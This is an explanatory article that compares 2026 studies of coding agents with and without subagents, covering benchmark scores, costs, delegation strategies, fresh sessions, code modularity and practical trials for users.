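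Subagents seldom saved time. Average running time rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark, and token use was 1.4 to 3.3 times the single agent's, depending on the product. In the 366 cases where the same product solved the same task with and without subagents, subagents were faster in 28% and at least a fifth faster in 13%. In one of the better cases, Kimi Code rebuilt the library justext in under 8 minutes instead of 12, because eight subagents prepared other files and checks while the main agent wrote the central algorithm.

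### A team designed for the experiment

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, built their own harness so that they could control what the subagents did. They ran it on all 200 ProgramBench tasks, three times per set-up, and found larger gains than Lyu and colleagues had with the same model. In the teams below, the main agent waited for its subagents to finish:

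| Set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol as the main agent | Tests passed | Cost per task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, minimal instructions | 52.1% | $0.24 | 1.9 min |
| One agent told to plan, implement and verify | 57.7% | $0.38 | 2.5 min |
| Team, minimal instructions | 61.8% | $1.28 | 6.5 min |
| Sol subagents only plan | 63.4% | $1.12 | 4.7 min |
| Sol subagents only implement | 59.6% | $0.78 | 4.3 min |
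| Sol subagents only verify | 60.0% | $1.07 | 5.0 min |
| Sol subagents work at every stage | 63.1% | $2.29 | 9.5 min |
| Luna subagents only plan | 60.1% | $0.40 | 3.7 min |
| Luna subagents only implement | 56.4% | $0.43 | 3.5 min |

Better instructions alone raised the single agent's score by 5.6 points for an extra 14 cents. Subagents that only planned added another 5.7 points for 74 cents. Using subagents at every stage doubled the team's cost without improving the score.

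Planning here includes finding out how the original program behaves, which several agents can do at once. Even the small model Luna was useful for this, and the team cost only two cents more than the single agent. When Luna wrote the code, the score fell below the single agent's. On Commit0-Lite, though, where the agent starts with an outline of the code, it worked best to delegate implementation rather than planning.

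When Samway and colleagues raised the number of Luna subagents from 2 to 16, teams that used them for planning gained 2.2 points. Each extra subagent in planning teams contributed about seven more runs of the original program and gave the main agent new information. Teams that used subagents for implementation or verification stopped improving after four. With more subagents writing code, each wrote a smaller piece and the weaker model wrote a larger share of the total, but the main agent did no more checking at the end.

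These averages are steadier than those of Lyu and colleagues because they cover more tasks and more runs. Scores on individual tasks still varied by 6 to 11 points between runs, but the standard deviation of a set-up's overall average was at most 1.4 points.

The effect of subagents depended on the model. On a 30-task sample, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 5.9 points from subagents at 2.3 times the cost. On the same sample, Haiku 4.5 delegated as readily as the GPT models and lost 4.0 points. Most team designs gained more on easy tasks than on hard ones, while Lyu and colleagues found the opposite.

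### More agents and more layers

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested other researchers' multi-agent methods in Codex. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single agent solved 76.7% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, while three existing methods solved between 67.5% and 71.5%. On NL2Repo, the single agent passed 48.7% of the tests, and the three methods passed between 41.0% and 47.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna also scored higher as a single agent on both benchmarks.

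Yuan and colleagues propose an explanation based on a graph of each run. Each point is a step, and a line joins two steps if the later one needs the earlier one's result. A bridge is a line whose removal splits the graph in two. Bridges are good places to hand over work because only one result has to pass between the two parts. Removing all *k* bridges from a connected graph leaves *k* + 1 parts. Coding runs had few bridges, since late steps often depended on many earlier ones.

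Their own method, SAIGE, starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge. It roughly matched the single agent on the two coding benchmarks. On AgentIF-OneDay, a set of everyday assistant tasks, it scored 71.8 compared with 53.6 for the single agent. Yuan and colleagues used those tasks to vary the number of agents, including the main agent, and the layers of subagents below it:

| Maximum number of agents | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
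|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5 | – | – |
| 3 | 69.3 | 67.9 | – |
| 4 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 5 | 67.3 | 58.3 | 58.8 |
| 6 | 64.0 | 60.2 | 56.8 |

The peak at four agents matches the structure of the tasks, whose graphs had an average of 2.82 bridges and so about 3.8 separate parts. A fifth agent has no natural part of its own, and a second layer adds another handover. Going from four agents to six nearly doubled the input tokens. Scores on research questions also peaked at four agents and one layer.

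Yuan and colleagues did not vary these limits on coding tasks, so the table does not show the ideal team size for software. The experiment by Samway and colleagues, which used sixteen planners, shows that a larger team can help when each member has something different to find out.

### Why the results disagree

ProgramBench appears in three of these studies, which makes it the best place to compare them. Li and colleagues report tokens instead of cost, so the last column gives their ratio of tokens:

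| Comparison on ProgramBench | Single agent: tests passed | Single agent: time | Gain with subagents | Cost or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 39 min | +1.2 points | 3.2 times |
| Samway and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, subagents plan | 57.7% | 2.5 min | +5.7 | 2.9 times |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 in Codex | 53.5% | 23 min | +4.8 | 2.9 times |
| Li and colleagues, Opus 5 in Claude Code | 1.8% | 39 min | −1.3 | 1.0 times |
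| Li and colleagues, Kimi K3 in Kimi Code | 1.5% | 40 min | +0.2 | 1.9 times |

The first two rows use the same model, but the single agent worked about fifteen times as long in the first. Lyu and colleagues set the reasoning effort to "xhigh". Samway and colleagues set it to "medium", and their agent stopped after about 22 tool calls. An agent that stops this early leaves a lot for subagents to add. The task samples differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the single agent in the first row had already passed 62.6% of the tests after spending $2. Samway and colleagues did not test whether one agent at a higher effort could match their teams at the same cost.

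Differences in effort probably also explain why the two studies disagree on whether a team helps more with easy or hard tasks. An agent that has worked for only two minutes may have missed behaviour in a simple program that a few more checks would reveal, so a team helps most there. After forty minutes, an agent has usually dealt with the simple programs, and most of the remaining failures are in the hard ones. Neither study varied the effort to test this explanation.

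The studies also gave the main agent different amounts of freedom. Lyu and colleagues let the model decide whether to delegate, and in Claude Code it often started few subagents or none. Li and colleagues switched on modes built for many parallel subagents, and the older methods that Yuan and colleagues tested divide the work by design. The worst losses came from these last two studies, on tasks with little to divide or with closely dependent steps. A short deadline makes too much delegation more harmful, as the seqtk run showed.

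Whether a comparison allows equal time or equal cost can matter as much as any of this. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) tested Claude Code with Opus 5.5 on two hard ProgramBench tasks, rebuilding ctags and pandoc, with two hours for each. Four coordinated copies of Claude Code scored 19 and 20 points higher than one. Those gains are close to the best that Lyu and colleagues saw on hard tasks in Claude Code. But four agents can do up to eight hours of work in two hours, so the result shows how much a team can add in a fixed time rather than for the same money.

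## Where the gain comes from, and when one agent can match it

When a run uses subagents, more agents check the program, some of them start with an empty context, and the code ends up in more files than when a single agent works alone. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu and colleagues examined these differences separately on hard ProgramBench tasks, where subagents had helped most. If one agent can get the same benefit from a better instruction or a new session, the user avoids most of the extra cost of subagents.

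### Agents that stop checking too soon

Lyu and colleagues ran 16 hard tasks with one agent, with subagents allowed, and with one agent that got an extra sentence. The sentence told it to try out the original program's whole interface before writing code, record the results, and check its own program against them before finishing. In this table, gains are in percentage points of hidden tests passed, and extra costs are relative to one agent without the sentence:

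| Model | One agent | Gain from the sentence | Extra cost | Gain from subagents | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +6.7 | +50% | +8.8 | +275% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +0.8 | +5% | +6.0 | +291% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | −1.5 | −9% | +2.8 | +176% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the sentence gave about three quarters of the subagents' gain for less than a fifth of their extra cost. The single agent seems to stop too soon. Lyu and colleagues read 17 of its runs, and every one ended just after one of the agent's own checks had passed. On skeema, a database tool, the agent never tested its program with a working database. On gittype, a typing trainer, it combined the normal output and error channels when comparing the two programs, so it couldn't see that its own program sent some error messages to the wrong channel. This error caused at least 56 hidden tests to fail in each run.

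The effect was largest on atlas, a tool for managing database schemas:

| Model | One agent | With the sentence | With subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47%, $2.20 | 75%, $3.80 | 77%, $31.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 70%, $3.50 | 73%, $1.60 | 79%, $9.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88%, $4.70 | 88%, $5.00 | 90%, $11.70 |

As on the random tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's subagents mainly investigated the original program, which is what the sentence tells a single agent to do. GPT-6.1 Sol works longer before it stops, so neither remedy adds much. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code stopped after an hour at 82%, then reached 91% when told to continue. In another run it reached 92% without being told to continue, so chance partly determines when an agent stops.

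The averages over 16 tasks depend heavily on a few of them. On atlas, broot, gittype and skeema, the sentence added an average of 21.3 points with GPT-5.6 Sol and subagents added 21.1. On the other 11 tasks with both results, the sentence added an average of 1.4 points and subagents added 4.2, and one poor run accounts for more than half of that difference. A single task, quinn, also makes the gain from subagents appear to decline more steeply across models. With GPT-6.1 Sol, subagents lowered the score on quinn by 28.4 points because one of them introduced a 30-second wait. Without quinn, the average gain falls from 8.1 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.9 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

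Early study of the original program also seems to explain why Samway and colleagues gained nothing more by continuing to delegate after planning. Their teams that delegated only during planning made 674 delegations over 600 runs, all before the first edit. Teams that delegated at every stage made 794 before the first edit and another 830 afterwards.

The sentence doesn't always help, though. In dsh, an open-source harness from DeepSeek, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped just as early on four hard tasks, and its average score was 57.5% with the sentence and 60.9% without it. NL2Repo provides only a written specification, so Lyu and colleagues told the agent to check every example in the specification instead. On four hard tasks, its average fell from 60.8% to 34.1%, partly because one run produced a package that wouldn't install. With subagents, the average was 64.9%, so they can help even when there is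 no original program to check against.

Giving the agent real tests worked much better. On sqlparse, a library in NL2Repo, Lyu and colleagues showed the agents 93 of the 461 hidden tests and scored them on the rest. An agent working alone passed 86.7%, and two runs with subagents passed 86.1% and 87.0%. When the agents saw no tests, an agent working alone averaged 71.5% and runs with subagents averaged 82.0%.

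### Starting again with an empty conversation

To see what subagents add when no agent may stop early, Lyu and colleagues chose three hard tasks: delta, a viewer for code changes; lightningcss, which compresses style sheets; and solar, a compiler for the programming language Solidity. Each time an agent declared itself finished, a message told it to continue. A single agent had up to 20 hours. A main agent with subagents usually had four, and an instruction to use up to 20 subagents and give each its own module. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Sol:

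| Task | One agent | With subagents | At equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| delta | 75.2% after 20 hours, $260 | 91.5% after 8.5 hours, $1,201 | 75.2% alone, 84.0% with subagents |
| lightningcss | 77.1% after 18.2 hours, $435 | 77.7% after 4 hours, $269 | 75.8% alone, 77.7% with subagents |
| solar | 66.4% after 8.4 hours, $128 | 46.0% after 4 hours, $73 | 56.4% alone, 45.7% with subagents |

The difference on lightningcss could be chance. On delta, the single agent gained only 8 of 949 tests in its last nine and a half hours. After six hours, its output matched the original's on all 34 examples supplied with the task, so it began generating random cases and fixing its output on those. In its last six hours, 79% of its rounds of editing and testing went into such cases. It hardly touched submodules, navigation or blame, where many hidden tests were still failing.

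A new session can break this habit. Lyu and colleagues took the single agent's code after 8 to 12 hours and had two agents continue from it. One resumed the old conversation, and the other started a new session every three hours. After an hour, the agent using new sessions was ahead on all three tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The lead was under one point with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the final scores were close in five of the six comparisons.

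The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol on delta. The resumed agent's notes listed syntax highlighting as the only open item, and 52 of its next 55 comparisons with the original were about it. Only one of the 173 failing tests concerned syntax highlighting, and the agent gained no tests in that hour. Two new sessions read the manual and compared 37 and 22 features, while the resumed agent compared 6. The new sessions gained 19 and 48 tests. At a total cost of $153, their code passed 91.7% and 89.3% of the tests, compared with 90.1% for a team that had started from scratch and 82.5% for the resumed agent.

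When GPT-5.6 Sol got stuck on delta, the harness had compacted the conversation 15 times, and every summary still identified the exact case the agent was working on. Because of these summaries, the agent kept returning to the same narrow target. This isn't quite context rot in the usual sense, since the agent hadn't lost track of its work.

Lyu and colleagues also gave the same unfinished code to a new main agent with subagents. This agent improved the code sooner than a single new session did. But once it had spent as much as the chain of new sessions, it scored about the same as the chain when both used GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.5 points lower when both used GPT-6.1 Sol. When progress stalls, a new session is therefore the better option to try first.

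New sessions didn't close the gap everywhere. With GPT-5.6 Sol on delta, they ended at 77% and 79%, well below what the team that had started from scratch reached for the same money, so an empty context can't explain the team's advantage there.

### One large file or many small ones

The teams' code was also organised differently. These are medians over the three tasks, with the single agent and the team compared at equal cost:

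| | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | With subagents | GPT-6.1 Sol alone | With subagents | Original program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 1 | 20 | 21 | 26 | 99 |
| Lines of code | 4,193 | 11,418 | 8,341 | 16,130 | 27,030 |
| Lines per function | 33 | 24 | 30 | 21 | 18 |

Working alone on delta, GPT-5.6 Sol put all 7,728 lines in one file, and GPT-6.1 Sol put 89% of its lines in a single file. Delta was the only task on which the team finished clearly ahead with both models. Modularity could explain the team's lead, because a program split into modules is easier to extend without disturbing the rest.

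The evidence for this is thin. On lightningcss, GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote a single file and did about as well as the team. The teams also wrote far more code, so they may have scored higher because they built more features, regardless of how they arranged them. Across 20 tasks in ordinary runs, the number of files hardly predicted the gain from subagents (correlation 0.10), while the number of lines predicted it somewhat better (0.37). Extra files can also be a burden. In the larger teams that Samway and colleagues tested, additional programmers left the main agent more files to integrate.

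One experiment on delta came close to testing the idea by giving a single agent the team's instruction to divide the work into modules and test each one, but no subagents. After four hours it averaged 57.6%, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary single agent and 67.9% for a team. The instruction therefore explains at most about a quarter of the team's lead. Lyu and colleagues didn't repeat this test on the other tasks.

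Some gains come from a second attempt. Li and colleagues compared 131 pairs of runs in which subagents had improved the score or saved substantial time. When Codex rebuilt the game environment Halite, the main agent and a subagent each wrote a version, and the main agent combined the best parts. The combined program passed 292 of 391 tests, while the single agent's program didn't build. Li and colleagues picked these pairs for their good results, so the pairs show how subagents can help but not how often.

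### Why the agents' own tests missed a serious break

Code is coupled when a change in one place can affect features elsewhere. In the earlier login example, every setting passes through the function `duration()`. If someone changes `duration()` to reject zero, a setting that uses zero to mean "never" stops working, but a test with a lifetime of 15 minutes still passes.

The team on solar ran into this problem. Its main agent added a check that rejected a string followed by a line break, but every import line in a Solidity program contains one. It then ran 27 one-line test programs of its own, and all of them passed. It soon added a second faulty check. Within half an hour, 160 of the 1,978 hidden tests had gone from passing to failing, and 157 were still failing at the end.

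The number of tests wasn't the problem. Had the agent drawn 27 inputs at random from the hidden tests, the chance of hitting at least one of the broken ones would have been

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{160}{1978}\right)^{27} \approx 0.90$$

The agent's own inputs were too alike. When Lyu and colleagues gave the broken code to four new sessions, each wrote programs with several lines and found the first fault within 38 minutes.

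The same thing happened in other team runs. In 14 of 15 breaks in coupled code, the agent tested its program after the edit, but not with any input that the edit had made invalid. Single agents made such mistakes too, but failed fewer tests because of them. Subagents usually didn't cause the breaks. Only 6 of the 15 involved their code, and on solar they were idle when the main agent made both faulty edits.

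These breaks account for only part of the team's loss on solar. Restoring the 157 tests would have raised its score from 46% to about 54%, still below the single agent's 66%. Two repeat runs lost fewer tests this way and scored 54% and 57%. Which setup scores higher can also depend on the model and product. In Claude Code, Opus 5.5 scored 91.5% on solar with subagents and 81.3% alone, but the team cost $167 and the single agent $102.

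A team can also miss work needed to connect two agents' parts. When Codex built an interpreter for the language Lua, the main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of active function calls, but no agent was responsible for providing it. The single agent passed 76 tests that the team failed, and 69 needed this access.

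Li and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in Kimi Code, where one subagent's function returned file permissions as a number while another subagent's tests expected text such as "755". The first test of the combined program exposed the mismatch, and the main agent corrected it. Only 5 of the 804 coordination failures they recorded were missing agreements like this one, and another 16 involved work that no agent was responsible for.

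Letting the agents talk to each other may not prevent these gaps. When Samway and colleagues gave every agent a messaging tool, 84% of messages in the strongest teams went to the main agent, and scores didn't improve.

### Forced delegation on a systems task

In *SINGULARITY-BENCH*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours to build software that runs a large language model on four GPUs. The test then replayed real requests from coding agents and calculated how much the completed requests would earn per hour of GPU time at fixed prices. SGLang, an established program written by people for this job, earned $8.18.

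When the prompt merely allowed subagents, neither model used any. Zhou and colleagues therefore required at least five delegated tasks:

| Model | Income alone | Income with subagents | Model cost alone | Model cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | $7.31 | $10.32 | $55.83 | $101.63 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | $9.70 | $2.09 | $42.78 | $69.86 |

The two models divided the work very differently. Opus 5.5 started six subagents. Each subagent that wrote or measured low-level GPU code had its own GPU, with a memory limit, so it could test its work on real hardware. Opus kept control of the server and forbade most subagents from starting it or stopping other processes.

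GPT-6.1 Sol started 18 subagents and gave them small patches to write, but did all the GPU work itself. When it had worked alone, it had discarded the task's slow server within an hour and written its own, which split each layer of the model across all four GPUs. With subagents, it kept the supplied model code, which put different layers on different GPUs, because one subagent had warned that a rewrite would be a large job.

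Every experiment also had to go through the main agent, which spent about 28% of its tool calls on coordination. With subagents, it completed 8 full-length trials, compared with 21 when it worked alone. The finished server took 34 seconds to handle a typical request, compared with about 8 seconds for the one the agent built alone. Much of what the subagents wrote was never included in the finished server.

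Both comparisons rest on one run per set-up, and the single-agent baseline for Opus is weak because that agent stopped after 7.2 of its 12 hours. At a lower effort setting, Opus alone worked for 9.4 hours and earned $11.07, more than the team, at a model cost of $90.77. At the highest setting, it earned $11.52. Much of the apparent gain from subagents may therefore have come from working longer, which one agent could do too. GPT-6.1 Sol's loss is harder to explain as an unlucky run, because its records show how delegation led it to keep the poor design.

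### Tests to run before paying for subagents

These findings suggest three cheap trials with a single agent. To judge the results, the user needs tests or inputs the agent hasn't seen, and a copy of the code from before each trial.

**Ask for better checks.** This works best when there is an older version or another program to compare with. The instruction could be:

```text
Before writing code, go through everything the old program can do.
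Save its output for normal, unusual and invalid inputs.
Before you finish, compare your program with these results.
Then write new inputs that differ from all the earlier ones,
and correct any difference you find.
```

If the project has tests, the user should give the agent some and hold back the rest. A plain request to continue is also worth trying once, but if the agent finds nothing new, repeating it probably won't help. On delta, MiniMax-M3 stopped with about a quarter of the tests passing, and in two continued runs it declared itself finished ten times in a row without improving.

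**Starting a new session** is worth trying when the results on the held-back tests stop rising, or when the agent keeps returning to one feature. The user can copy the project, continue the old session in one copy, start a new session in the other, and compare them after an hour. In the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, new sessions cost about $12 to $18 an hour. The new session should get the code, the manual and any reference program, but not the old session's list of unfinished items. In 4 of 11 such handovers, the new agent's first build overwrote the only copy of the original program, so the user should keep a spare copy where the agent can't change it.

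If most of the code is in one file, the user can ask the agent to split it by feature and keep shared code small. Lyu and colleagues predict that this would help a single agent, but the experiment on delta suggests the effect is modest. The request is easiest to make at the start, and newer models often split the code without being asked. After any change to shared code, the agent should use new inputs to test the features it wasn't working on.

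If the held-back tests still fail in many unrelated features, subagents can divide the remaining work. Each should get a complete part of the job and a way to test it, while the main agent handles the connections between parts.

Subagents can be worth using under a deadline even when a single agent would eventually do as well. In all six pairs of runs on delta and solar in Claude Code, Opus 5.5 with subagents was ahead of a single agent after two hours. Given four hours, a single agent reached about the same scores as the runs with subagents had in two. It averaged 66.5% on delta and 71.4% on solar, compared with 70.5% and 69.6% with subagents.
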